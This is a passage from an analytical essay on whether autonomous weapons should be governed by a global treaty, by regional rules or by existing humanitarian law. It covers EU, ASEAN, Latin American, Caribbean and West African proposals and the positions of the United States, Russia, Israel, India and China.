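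Stop Killer Robots argues that if some states refuse to join, those that still value international law "must undertake it nevertheless", to protect legal norms and civilians and to restore confidence in rule-making. In the model, this is a gain that does not depend on what the enemy does. A government that valued it at 1.5 would come out 0.5 ahead in the regional pact that failed above. This is a serious reply to the exposure argument, but it supports regional rules equally well, so a campaigner who relies on it cannot also object that regional rules leave their members exposed.

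Exposure is therefore a reason to cover the main military powers. It supports a binding rule only indirectly, because a voluntary declaration would remove the danger just as well if all those powers kept it. But if they took the declaration so lightly that q rose above two thirds, the pact would fail even if every state joined.

### Parts, software and companies that cross borders

Autonomous weapons contain many of the same parts as civilian products. Guterres told a conference on civilian AI in July 2026, "The same models and chips have moved onto the battlefield" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Simmons-Edler and colleagues say the gap between civilian and military uses of AI is unusually small. They list 26 AI-enabled or uncrewed military systems from nine countries, including Estonia, Iran and Turkey as well as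 the United States, China and Russia. Some are planning tools, not weapons, but the list shows how widely the technology has spread. The Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia in July carried computers made by Nvidia, an American company, although the United States has restricted exports of advanced electronics to Russia since 2022.

Companies can also move to avoid a regional rule. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a book on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) writes that AI technology "pays no heed to boundaries" and that companies tend to seek out more permissive jurisdictions. He is writing about AI in general, but applied to weapons, his point would be that if the EU prohibited a type of drone, a manufacturer could move its engineers to a country that allowed it and sell the drone from there. The manufacturer could not do this if every country enforced the prohibition.

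A further worry is that a regional ban would limit only what the region's own companies supplied, so buyers could go elsewhere. The ICRC expects autonomous weapons to spread "like any other weapon", including to armed groups and criminal organisations. In a video message to the review conference on 16 November, Guterres asked governments to prevent both the use and the spread of the weapons (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’*, 2026).

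These are good reasons for rules that are global and binding. A company obeys the law of the country where it works, so governments would have to turn any international promise into licences, inspections and criminal penalties. But the threat of relocation is probably weaker for weapons than for other AI products, because arms manufacturers depend on their home governments as customers and usually need permission to take military technology abroad.

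A ban on certain weapons would not control their parts. A small computer that can recognise a propane tank can also count cattle, and it would stay on sale if a treaty prohibited only the finished weapon. Restricting the parts would take export controls, which depend more on including the main suppliers than on having many members. According to Guterres, the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced AI are concentrated in a handful of companies and countries. An agreement among those countries might achieve more than a much larger treaty without them. Even that agreement would do little about attack drones like those found in Ukraine, which need only cheap and common electronics.

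Manufacturers might gain from a single set of rules. The ICRC argues that new rules would give developers clarity, lower their legal risks and spare them costly redesigns. A company that sells to ten armies would rather build one product for all of them. A voluntary technical standard could be enough for this, if all the buyers used it. India, which has its own arms industry, raised the opposite concern in September, asking that any framework leave room for legitimate research and avoid stigmatising new technology, according to the United Nations transcript. A global rule that was too broad would create these problems for developers everywhere.

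### Allies under different rules

Allied armies share targets, airfields, ammunition and often commanders. Different rules on autonomous weapons would make this cooperation harder. Supporters of a treaty have given this argument little attention. The ICRC comes closest, writing that new rules would "promote shared standards across countries", but it mentions this as a benefit for developers and does not discuss alliances. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction.

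If allies all had the same rules on autonomous weapons, they would not have to work out whether they could lawfully support each other's use of them. Suppose EU states banned weapons that select people as targets, the United States kept them, and their armies were defending the same part of the Estonian border. An Estonian officer under attack might want to ask an American unit for support, knowing it would send drones of this kind. A German radar crew might have information the drones needed, and a French unit might control the only airfield they could fly from. Each army would need legal advice on whether its help broke its own rules. In the worst case, commanders would have to divide the front according to which weapons each army could lawfully support.

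Negotiators dealt with this problem in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty that the United States has not joined. Article 21 lets members take part in military operations with states that might use the prohibited weapons. Members may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is exclusively theirs. A similar clause could allow European armies to fight beside American ones, although it would also let them benefit from weapons they had renounced.

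Allies need common rules only with one another. NATO's 32 members could agree on theirs without Brazil or India, and they already coordinate much of their equipment and procedure through standards that are not treaties. The needs of alliances are therefore not an argument for a global rule or a binding one, and they can even support regional law. Torregrosa Basco, in *Emerging technologies and the laws of war*, argues that the EU has a duty to regulate military AI and to promote responsible rules internationally. She contributes to Finabel, a centre that works to help European armies operate together, but her main reason is the gap left by the AI Act rather than the needs of joint operations.

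If most European states joined a treaty and the United States refused, the treaty would create the division between allies that this argument warns about. The effect on alliances, like the effect on exposure, depends more on which states join than on how many.

### The same protection for civilians everywhere

The ICRC calls autonomous weapons "a threat to people everywhere". The Philippines told the September meeting that the issue "concerns us all" and that the great military powers should not be the main ones to discuss it, according to the United Nations transcript. Both statements imply the moral argument, though neither makes it in full, that a civilian's protection from these weapons should not depend on where they live or which army attacks.

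Regional rules are badly suited to this aim because a rule on weapons restrains the army that has accepted it and does not protect a territory. An EU ban would protect people in a distant country where European soldiers were fighting, but not people in Warsaw if Russia attacked the city. The 19-year-old student who died at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would have been no safer if every state west of Russia had prohibited such drones. Civilians need a rule that binds their attacker, and they cannot know in advance who that will be. This is the best argument against relying on regional rules alone, and it supports a rule that is both global and binding.

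The danger appears to be growing. In August Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's arms and conduct of hostilities unit, told reporters that armies were using autonomous weapons in "broader environments", with a greater risk to civilians. But Al-Monitor (2026), which reported his remarks, also noted that experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia do not necessarily contradict this, since the drones seem to have aimed at objects. Supporters of a treaty are therefore arguing partly from harm they expect.

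Distinction, proportionality and precautions are customary law for every army, so civilians already have much the same legal protection everywhere. The argument for equal protection therefore depends on the claim that these rules leave a gap. The ICRC makes that claim most directly about weapons that target people. It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using them would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

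A global treaty can also give everyone the same weak protection. The expert group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations transcript, the ICRC regrets that the text bans neither weapons that target people nor unpredictable ones, although the second ban had broad support. Austria called the result "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. A regional group that wanted the stronger bans could adopt them without these delegations. Supporters of a global treaty have to decide how much protection they would give up to bring in another military power. For civilians, the right amount depends on how likely that power is to attack them.

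The ICRC fears that autonomous weapons designed to attack people would find their way into law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A new CCW protocol would apply in war, so it would prevent police use only if it stopped states from developing the weapons at all. This is one reason the ICRC wants its proposed ban to cover development.

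### Naming and prosecuting violations

General rules leave room for disagreement about what they require. Guterres and Spoljaric wrote in *Joint call by the UN Secretary General* (2023) that without a specific agreement on autonomous weapons, states "can hold different views about how these general rules apply". Austria warned in September 2026 of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law. New Zealand argued that a binding instrument would create "common obligations and standards" and improve compliance.

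The disagreement over when an attack begins shows why a single global instrument matters. The ICRC's answer is that an attack begins when the weapon is activated. A government that rejects this answer can deny that its commander had to be sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful. Outsiders may consider a strike unlawful, but they would first have to establish that the commander had that duty.

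A specific rule could let governments identify a violation without first agreeing on what proportionality means. The ICRC wants to limit the area in which an autonomous weapon operates and how long it stays active. If a treaty required commanders to set such limits, investigators could check what limits the commander had set and whether the weapon had stayed within them. A regional treaty would make this possible only among its members. European governments could condemn a Russian strike for breaking their standard, but Russia would never have accepted it.

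The benefit disappears if the common rule is vague. An earlier draft from the Geneva talks required "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. Russia told the September meeting that human control is important but states should decide its specific forms and methods. A global treaty on those terms would allow all the national interpretations that Austria wants to avoid. A precise regional rule would be more useful for judging its members than a global one that each government could define for itself.

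Governments that warn against fragmented rules do not all want a treaty. South Africa wants to keep the subject in the CCW and negotiate there. In the United Nations transcript, Russia also calls the CCW the best possible platform and says that discussing the weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive, but it rejects new prohibitions. India warns against a "parallel set of rules" and asks for more time for the expert group to deliberate. For Russia and India, the need for a single forum is a reason to continue discussions there. The wish for a single standard supports a global rule, but it does not by itself show that the rule should be binding.

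Binding law matters more when the aim is to prosecute someone. Guterres and Spoljaric fear a world in which responsibility for errors and violations "becomes harder to establish", and Guterres told the Security Council that AI must not become "a convenient alibi". A declaration cannot solve this, because a court can convict a commander only of an act that was already a crime when it was committed. Even a treaty may not be enough, because a ban makes the state responsible for breaking it but does not automatically make the commander a war criminal. States banned blinding lasers under the CCW in 1995 but did not add their use to the war crimes in the statute of the International Criminal Court until 2017. That amendment covers only states that accept it, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are not members of the court. National courts could try such cases sooner if their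 parliaments made violating the treaty a crime.

For a global treaty to work, governments would also have to be willing to accuse friendly states of breaking it. According to Chesterman, many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. A specific, shared rule would make such silence more embarrassing but would not oblige them to object.

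## The case for regional rules

Neighbouring countries that want limits on autonomous weapons can adopt them without waiting for Russia, India and the United States to agree. They can make the limits as strict as they like and enforce them through institutions they already have. European analysts have made several such proposals, but the most detailed one comes from Southeast Asia.

### Reasons not to wait

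Ngô Di Lân, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, argued in a 2025 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) should set its own rules. He cites that year's border fighting between Cambodia and Thailand, which ended when the two countries' leaders met and agreed on a ceasefire. If armies with loitering munitions and ground robots clashed there, he warns, an attack might come seconds after detection, leaving no time for anyone to intervene. He sees the same danger in the South China Sea, where coast guards, navies, maritime militias and civilian ships crowd the same waters.

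Ngô also worries about imported weapons. Southeast Asian armies will probably lag behind the stronger powers in this technology for years, so they will buy their weapons from those powers. The weapons will come with software and training that reflect the seller's ideas about when to fire, and a small state without rules of its own may simply adopt those ideas. A global treaty written to suit the main exporters would do little to prevent this.

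His proposed agreement would prohibit weapons that select and strike people without further oversight and require a human veto over any lethal action. It would also suspend the riskiest deployments for at least three to five years. Members would notify one another of tests and keep a hotline for incidents. The agreement would take effect once a set number of states had ratified it, so a government that chose to stay out could not delay it for the others.

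A milder option is to regulate encounters between armed forces instead of the weapons. *Proposing a Regional Normative Framework*, a book chapter, recommends common procedures and channels for calming a crisis, modelled on guidelines that ASEAN members already use when their military aircraft and ships meet. Such rules suit neighbours because their forces meet most often. The rules also wouldn't put members at a disadvantage in a war with a non-member.

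A region may also be able to enforce its rules better than a global body could. If an EU government breaks an ordinary EU law, the Commission can take the government to the Court of Justice, which can fine it. No global treaty on conventional weapons has a court with that power. But the advantage would disappear if EU governments adopted the rules under their common foreign and security policy, where the court has almost no jurisdiction.

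Regional law can also help states develop global law. The Organization of American States adopted a convention against illicit firearms trafficking in 1997, and negotiators drew heavily on it for the United Nations Firearms Protocol of 2001. A regional agreement on autonomous weapons could similarly show whether armies can work with a particular definition of human control.

### Proposals for the European Union

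The EU's AI Act excludes military uses. Among European analysts who regret this, some want the EU to regulate its own members, while others mainly want it to lead a global effort.

In a June 2023 commentary for the Brussels think tank CEPS, written while lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, Rosanna Fanni calls for an EU framework for military and dual-use AI. Like the Act, it would sort uses by risk, and it would guide how armed forces and companies develop, buy and use the technology. She argues that without it, each government will set different rules and leave gaps or, in the worst case, leave the arms industry to manage the risks alone.

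Fanni concedes that defence is not an EU competence but replies that the EU "found ways around this" after Russia invaded Ukraine. It did so by paying for weapons for Ukraine from a fund outside its ordinary budget, under decisions that member governments took unanimously. Those governments could also agree unanimously on rules for autonomous weapons, but agreeing to pay for arms did not commit them to letting the EU decide how their own armies use them.

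Sabina Kulueva argues in an October 2025 policy brief for the European Student Think Tank that lawmakers should revise the AI Act to cover military AI. She is more concerned about software that advises political and military leaders before a war than about autonomous weapons, because the software's errors could push leaders towards force. She adds that EU states with different AI models might interpret the same cyberattack differently. This is a good argument for common standards, but it does not show that armies need a common rule on which weapons may choose their own targets.

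*Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* (Csernatoni, 2024), an article for the think tank Carnegie Europe, gives priority to a global effort. Csernatoni wants the EU to build a coalition for the worldwide governance of military AI and use the AI Act to promote international agreement. She also calls for an EU strategy to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons and an EU framework for military and dual-use AI based on the Act's levels of risk. She does not specify whether either should be binding law.

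Csernatoni considers the argument for leaving military AI to national governments "increasingly feeble", partly because the technology's effects cross borders. Cross-border effects support a global treaty at least as well as an EU law. Her other reason is that the European Defence Fund proves that member states can coordinate on defence. The fund does prove this, and its bar on some autonomous weapons proves that they can attach conditions to shared money. It doesn't prove that they would accept limits on what they buy with national money.

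In *The EU and Military AI Governance*, a working paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Creutz, Javadi and colleagues (2024) want the EU to build coalitions abroad, mainly with like-minded states. They argue that it would make no sense for any state, least of all a great power, to accept "one-sided limitations" on military AI. They expect the EU to promote global rules before it makes any at home.

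In autumn 2023, Erasmus University Rotterdam sent a survey to 2,996 specialists, and 479 answered. Of these, 73 per cent thought the EU was willing to form a coalition for the global regulation of military AI, but only 51 per cent thought it was able to. About 60 per cent wanted the EU to give priority to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and 67 per cent wanted it to set up a new multilateral forum, so many must have wanted both. About 61 per cent believed that the rivalry between the United States and China was holding the EU back.

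Because the response rate was 16 per cent, people who already cared about EU regulation may be over-represented. The questions that Creutz and colleagues report also all concern global regulation, so the answers provide little evidence of whether experts would support binding EU rules for European armies.

Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, draws ideas for global talks from the AI Act. She recommends its focus on specific risks, its consultation of many interested parties and its investment in an oversight body. Within the EU, she asks for more consistency between civilian and military policy, a much smaller request than Kulueva's.

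### Whether the EU's market could spread its rules

Some of these proposals rely on the EU's record of spreading its civilian rules abroad, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels Effect. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes two steps in this process. A Guatemalan company that wants to keep selling in Europe has to follow the EU's AI rules. Having paid to comply, it lobbies its own government to impose the same rules on its competitors at home. The EU thus changes another country's law without negotiating a treaty.

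The first step depends on a market too valuable for companies to lose. According to *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), which criticises the theory, companies often adopt European rules even where they have no legal force, because exclusion from the EU would be worse than the high cost of compliance. Companies also have more reason to do this if making one product for every country is cheaper than making a separate version for Europe.

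Weapons do not fit this pattern well, because governments buy them and the manufacturers that worry Europe most have no European sales to lose. The makers of Russia's V2U drone do not supply the German army, so a German purchasing rule gives them no reason to change it. China's main arms companies are in much the same position.

American companies sell to Europe. Creutz and colleagues suggest that if Washington and Brussels drift apart, the EU's best option would be to extend the AI Act's risk framework to defence. American suppliers would then have to comply or lose ground to European competitors. But they add that this would work only if Europe made a concerted effort to catch up in military AI. Until then, a European army that needs an American weapon has little power to dictate its design. Creutz and colleagues warn that the Brussels Effect "may well be reversed as regards military AI".

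Manufacturers can also make separate versions of a weapon fairly easily, because much of its autonomy is in software. A company could sell European armies a drone that waits for an operator's approval and sell the same drone elsewhere with that step removed. The company would satisfy the European rule without changing what other armies use.

Lobbying would also be less effective. A civilian company may persuade its government to copy European rules so that its competitors face the same disadvantage. For an arms company, the government is usually the largest customer and decides what the weapon must do. If the Pentagon wants drones that choose their own targets, a supplier that would prefer a common standard is unlikely to change its mind.

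The EU has more influence over companies that need its money or its orders. Ukraine, whose firms can join European Defence Fund projects, will have to adopt EU law before it becomes a member. South Korean, Turkish and Israeli manufacturers also sell to European armies and might add a control or a record of targeting decisions to win a contract. This influence could spread some safeguards among friendly suppliers, but it would not affect the weapons of Europe's most likely enemy.

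Rules for civilian products would not fill the gap, since the AI Act does not stop an army from arming a civilian drone. Fanni also sees a risk that requirements for human oversight may be unworkable for dual-use systems that operate autonomously or in secret. She warns that armed forces that paid little attention to civilian digital policy may be unprepared for these requirements.

### The regional declarations

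Outside Europe, several regional groups have adopted texts on autonomous weapons. None creates regional law, and almost all call for a global treaty.

The first, the Belén Communiqué, came out of a February 2023 meeting in Costa Rica that nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean attended. Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, quote and explain it in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. In the communiqué, governments promised to work together for the "urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" with prohibitions and regulations. They called it "paramount" to maintain meaningful human control, but they did not promise to give up any weapon. They also did not choose a forum, referring to both the CCW and "other multilateral fora".

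The campaign group Article 36 counts 33 states behind the communiqué. In *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, it stresses that the meeting included Caribbean states that do not take part in the CCW. Regional meetings are useful in practice because small governments can agree on a position close to home and then take it to the United Nations as a group.

According to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*, seven Central American states repeated the Belén request in 2023, as did 22 leaders at that year's Ibero-American summit. The leaders of Spain and Portugal were among the 22, so two EU members have joined a regional call for a treaty. The Central American Parliament has also urged its member governments to support a global ban on developing, producing and using the weapons.

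The Caribbean Community, or CARICOM, adopted a more specific declaration on 6 September 2023. In its main commitment, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, governments agreed to cooperate towards a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that can use force without meaningful human control. They also wanted to prohibit weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons" and regulate the rest. The declaration repeatedly refers to an international instrument and contains no rules for a regional ban, although the commitment is loosely worded and its clause on weapons against people, read alone, could be mistaken for a promise by the Caribbean states to ban them at home.

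In *The Caribbean should ban lethal autonomous weapons*, a Caribbean Times article based on his address to the same conference, the diplomat Sir Ronald Sanders urged governments to seriously consider a ban "now". The governments instead agreed to work with the region's security agency on a common position, as InDepthNews' *Caribbean Moving Against Killer Robots* reports. They also asked for money and technical help to take a full part in international talks.

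Governments from the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) met in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), they commit to supporting the urgent negotiation of a binding treaty, strengthening regional cooperation, talking to outside organisations and experts, and working towards a common regional position. They describe their common positions as a contribution to "the broader global effort", but their concerns are regional. They mention a history of conflict, terrorism and poorly regulated arms traffic, and fear that autonomous weapons will be easy to copy and will reach criminals and armed groups. ECOWAS can make binding law, but it does not do so through conference communiqués.

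Later statements from Asia and the Pacific are weaker. Ngô reports that in July 2025 ASEAN's foreign ministers expressed concern about the "negative consequences and impact of autonomous weapon systems" on security and stability, which falls far short of the agreement he proposes. In April 2026 the subject came up at an ASEAN Regional Forum meeting on disarmament, where the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt spoke (Kmentt 2026, *Remarks by Ambassador Kmentt at the ASEAN Regional Forum Inter-Sessional Meeting*). In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots' *Pacific Island States and the Governance of Autonomous Weapons Systems* was still urging Pacific governments to call for a treaty.

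These declarations are good evidence that many governments want global rules, but they offer little evidence of demand for regional law. The governments had met as a region and could have drafted regional rules, yet they called for a global treaty. That choice makes sense because few of these states make advanced weapons, and a promise to renounce them would not restrain the foreign armies or traffickers they worry about.

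### Latin America without nuclear weapons

Regions have made binding weapons law before. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American governments opened for signature in 1967, prohibits its members from testing, using, making or acquiring nuclear weapons, and from letting anyone else station them on their territory. All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean now belong to it.

Two protocols bind outside powers. Under the first, Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of the territories they are responsible for in the region. Under the second, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. All five had ratified this protocol by 1979, the Soviet Union last. Some added conditions, and the United States reserved the right to reconsider if a member attacked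 with the help of a nuclear power.

Several circumstances made the Treaty of Tlatelolco workable. No country in the region had nuclear weapons, so members could give up the option of acquiring them without weakening their existing defences. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had just shown them the danger of hosting another country's weapons. The outside powers could readily promise not to use nuclear weapons against members because none of them needed to threaten Latin America with such weapons. Inspectors could also check compliance by accounting for nuclear material, which is scarce and measurable.

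States could join the treaty at different times. By default it would take effect only when every state in the region and all the relevant outside powers had ratified it, but a government could waive that condition and be bound immediately, and most did. Argentina and Brazil, the two countries most capable of building a bomb, were not fully bound until 1994. By then they had ended their nuclear rivalry and begun inspecting each other's facilities. The treaty gave them an existing agreement to join, but it had not ended the rivalry.

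Ngô models his proposal on Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone, which took effect in 1997. In its first 25 years, none of the five nuclear powers signed its protocol, although China repeatedly offered to. One obstacle was that the zone includes the members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, where foreign navies operate. Ngô wants outside powers to respect ASEAN's rules on autonomous weapons in much the same waters, so they would probably raise the same objection.

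### West Africa's controls on small arms

The ECOWAS convention on small arms and light weapons covers weapons that armies use every day. Governments adopted it in 2006 to replace a voluntary moratorium from 1998, and it took effect in 2009. It prohibits members from moving such weapons into, out of or through their territory unless they obtain an exemption, for example for national defence, policing or peacekeeping. A government applies for one to the ECOWAS Commission, which consults the other members. The convention allows no exemption for deliveries to armed groups that the importing state has not authorised.

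Members accepted the convention because it did not weaken them against a hostile army. They could still equip their soldiers, and the main threat came from traffickers and rebels, whom all of them wanted to disarm. Most members also imported their weapons, so few had an arms industry to protect.

The ECOWAS convention on small arms has not stopped the illicit trade. Weapons flowed into the Sahel after the Libyan government collapsed in 2011, and regional rules could do little about a source outside the region. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, where armed groups are especially active, left ECOWAS in January 2025. The convention is still a useful model for addressing the dangers that the Freetown communiqué describes. West African governments could require one another to obtain the same kind of exemption before buying autonomous weapons, so each would know what its neighbours were buying.

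### Europe and Russia

Europe has few of these advantages. Under a European ban, countries would give up a weapon that their most likely enemy already uses. Russia would have to make the promise that the nuclear powers made to Latin America, but it has rejected new restrictions. Even a signed promise might not reassure its neighbours, because Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil, and later invaded.

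Western governments turned down a regional weapons ban for a similar reason during the Cold War. In 1957 Adam Rapacki, Poland's foreign minister, proposed a zone without nuclear weapons in Poland, Czechoslovakia and the two German states. NATO governments rejected it, largely because it would have removed their nuclear weapons from West Germany while leaving the Soviet Union with more troops and tanks nearby than NATO had.

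A European arms treaty can work if it includes both sides. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft of NATO and the Soviet bloc and let each side inspect the other. Its members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. But they signed it as the Cold War was ending, when both sides wanted smaller armies. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. A regional treaty on autonomous weapons that covered Russia and its neighbours would meet the security objection, but at present it looks no easier to achieve than a global one.

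### What a region can regulate alone

Some regional rules do not depend on the enemy's consent. For example, the EU could extend the Defence Fund's ban to every common programme, though states could still develop the weapons with their own money.

Governments that buy drones together could use procurement rules to require a mode in which an operator approves each target, a limit on how long the weapon stays active, and a record of why it chose a target. They would not need a treaty because they could write these requirements into the contract. The rules would still allow autonomy, but they would give commanders more control over it and give investigators evidence after a mistake.

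Export rules affect sales more than defence. EU governments could add autonomy to their criteria for licensing arms exports, and refuse to sell weapons that target people to buyers who could not control them. Some buyers would go elsewhere, and European manufacturers would lose income that helps pay for their research, but the EU would at least not be the supplier.

States can also regulate what others do on their territory. Members of nuclear-weapon-free zones already refuse to host other countries' nuclear weapons, and a region could likewise refuse to let other countries test or station autonomous weapons there. Such a rule would suit the Pacific. Stop Killer Robots reports that governments there worry about other states using and testing weapons in the region and link the issue to their history of nuclear tests. The rule would be much less suitable for Estonia, which relies on allied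 forces and might have to stop them from bringing some of their drones.

Regional rules are easiest to justify for police and border guards, who do not face an enemy army. The EU already regulates AI in law enforcement and could ban autonomous weapons there without weakening any country's defences. The CARICOM declaration lists law enforcement and border security among its concerns. A regional law would also cover use outside war, which a CCW protocol would not.

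Armies' main objection is still that regional rules weaken only those who adopt them. Romansky describes governments unwilling to restrict themselves while "untethered rivals" exploit AI fully. As with the pact model, how much the rules weaken an army depends on what the permitted weapons can do. A drone that steers itself to a target chosen by its pilot can cope with much of Russia's jamming, but it can't replace a weapon that chooses its own targets when jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target, or when there are more attackers than operators can handle.

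European governments could reduce the risk by making a ban conditional, so that it no longer applied against an enemy that used the prohibited weapons first. Many states did this when they joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare, reserving the right to reply in kind. But an army can reply in kind only if it has already developed the weapons, trained with them and stockpiled them. A conditional ban would therefore restrict the first use of autonomous weapons but do little to stop European states from building them.

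## The case that existing law is enough

Some governments want no new binding rules on autonomous weapons, whether global or regional. Stop Killer Robots counts only about a dozen, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), but they include the United States, Russia and Israel. The Reuters article *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that all three argue existing humanitarian law is sufficient. India largely agrees. China supports a treaty in principle but would ban very little.

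### The United States

Under the law of war, an army may use any weapon that no rule prohibits. The United States started from this principle in a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It argued that no rule prohibits artificial intelligence as such, and that the rules on attacks apply whatever means an army uses. A commander who launches an autonomous drone therefore has the same duties as one who sends a bomber. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) had already called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons.

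The United States also objects to "meaningful human control", the standard that a treaty would probably contain, calling it vague and a political slogan. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary from a law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy, explains the American view that the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation. A system that shoots down incoming drones, for example, may need less of it than a loitering munition over a city. At the Geneva talks in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Because good faith concerns a person's state of mind rather than what they can make the weapon do, a commander could meet the American standard with a weapon that nobody can stop.

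A newer objection is about sovereignty. In the United States' *Explanation of vote* on a 2025 resolution about military AI, the Trump administration promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The resolution only continued a discussion, and it passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This objection would apply even to a text that only restated existing duties, because it does not depend on whether the law has gaps.

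Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles on autonomous weapons, based on humanitarian law, that the United States submitted with Britain, Japan, Poland and seven other states. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a senior diplomat says the US position hardened during 2026. The United States now prefers something closer to guidelines, and it formally asked at least six countries to support its view of the draft text.

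### Russia

Russia is the most categorical of the five. It told the other CCW parties that existing law "does not need to be adapted" to autonomous weapons (Russia, 2024). In a longer paper on military AI, Russia (2026) accepts that people must keep control but leaves each state to decide how, and adds that the control need not be direct. Possible methods include limits on targets, area and duration, a way to switch the weapon off, operator training, and quality checks in the factory.

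The ICRC wants a treaty to require several of the same limits, but Russia would let each government choose among them. A government could then train its operators, inspect its factories and claim to have kept control of a drone like the V2U, which nobody can call back after launch.

Russia also distrusts the people who would write the rules. It asks who would decide whether a state's use of AI is "responsible", and by what criteria. It suspects a group of leading countries of wanting standards that restrain "undesirable" countries but not themselves. It also rejects regional initiatives as a basis for future work, because they involve few states. In its view, human rights law and ethics would only complicate the discussion. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not even accept the word "negotiate" at the review conference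 in November 2026.

Russia's argument relies on states complying with the law in good faith, which its own conduct makes hard to believe. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) discusses the Russian position alongside the war in Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a 120 per cent rise in casualties from the year before. But some of the worst attacks came from drones guided through fibre-optic cables, which let pilots see the target and call off the strike until the last moment. Russian pilots have used them to hunt civilians. This is strong evidence that Russia breaks the existing rules, but it does little to show that autonomy is to blame, and a rule requiring human control would not have stopped a pilot who meant to kill civilians.

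### Israel and India

Israel's own 2025 submission to the Secretary-General was milder. It asked for a "pragmatic, balanced and incremental approach" and warned against stigmatising technology that may help armies obey the law. It recommended legal reviews, oversight by senior officials and a responsible chain of human command, which closely follow an American-led declaration that Israel has endorsed. Israel mainly argues that governments should move gradually, comparing their practice and adding guidance over time. It has been firmer about a treaty. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Israel was one of five states that voted against a UN call for negotiations in October 2026.

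In *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a working paper for the expert group, India supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The law already forbids using such weapons, so the ban would change little. India would also limit any framework to weapons designed for use against people, and exclude uncrewed vehicles and weapons already in service whose operators approve or supervise each attack. Governments would apply the rules through national policy, and safeguards such as automatic deactivation would be voluntary.

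India also interprets human control loosely. India (2025) told the expert group that human control does not require continuous human involvement, and that decisions made during design, programming and mission planning could be enough. On that reading, a person could exercise all the necessary control before the weapon was launched.

India cares more about access to technology than the United States does. It wants rules on how armies use weapons and on the weapons' effects, but no restrictions on their components. This may be because India spent decades under foreign technology controls after its 1974 nuclear test. It also wants to hold governments accountable if they help terrorists, presumably with Pakistan in mind.

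### China's narrow ban

In its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", once states agree on what the weapons are and which of them to regulate. It does not argue that existing law is enough, and it urges countries to exercise restraint in developing AI weapons.

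The weapons China would prohibit have five features, which it proposed in 2018. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, lists them:

- a payload large enough to kill
- no human intervention or control during the whole task
- no way to stop the weapon once someone has activated it
- killing and maiming regardless of conditions or targets
- an ability to learn from its surroundings and expand what it can do

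According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, the ban in China's 2022 working paper covers only weapons with all five listed features. Other weapons may be autonomous as long as people are involved to an "appropriate" degree.

Hardly any real weapon has all five features required for the ban to apply. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it and cannot be switched off, but it does not learn, so the ban would not cover it. The ban probably would not cover the V2U either, because it looks for particular kinds of target and nothing suggests that it learns in flight. A weapon with all five features would already be unlawful, since its user could not direct it at a military objective, and few commanders would want one. China can therefore support the ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to build.

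### How much control the law requires

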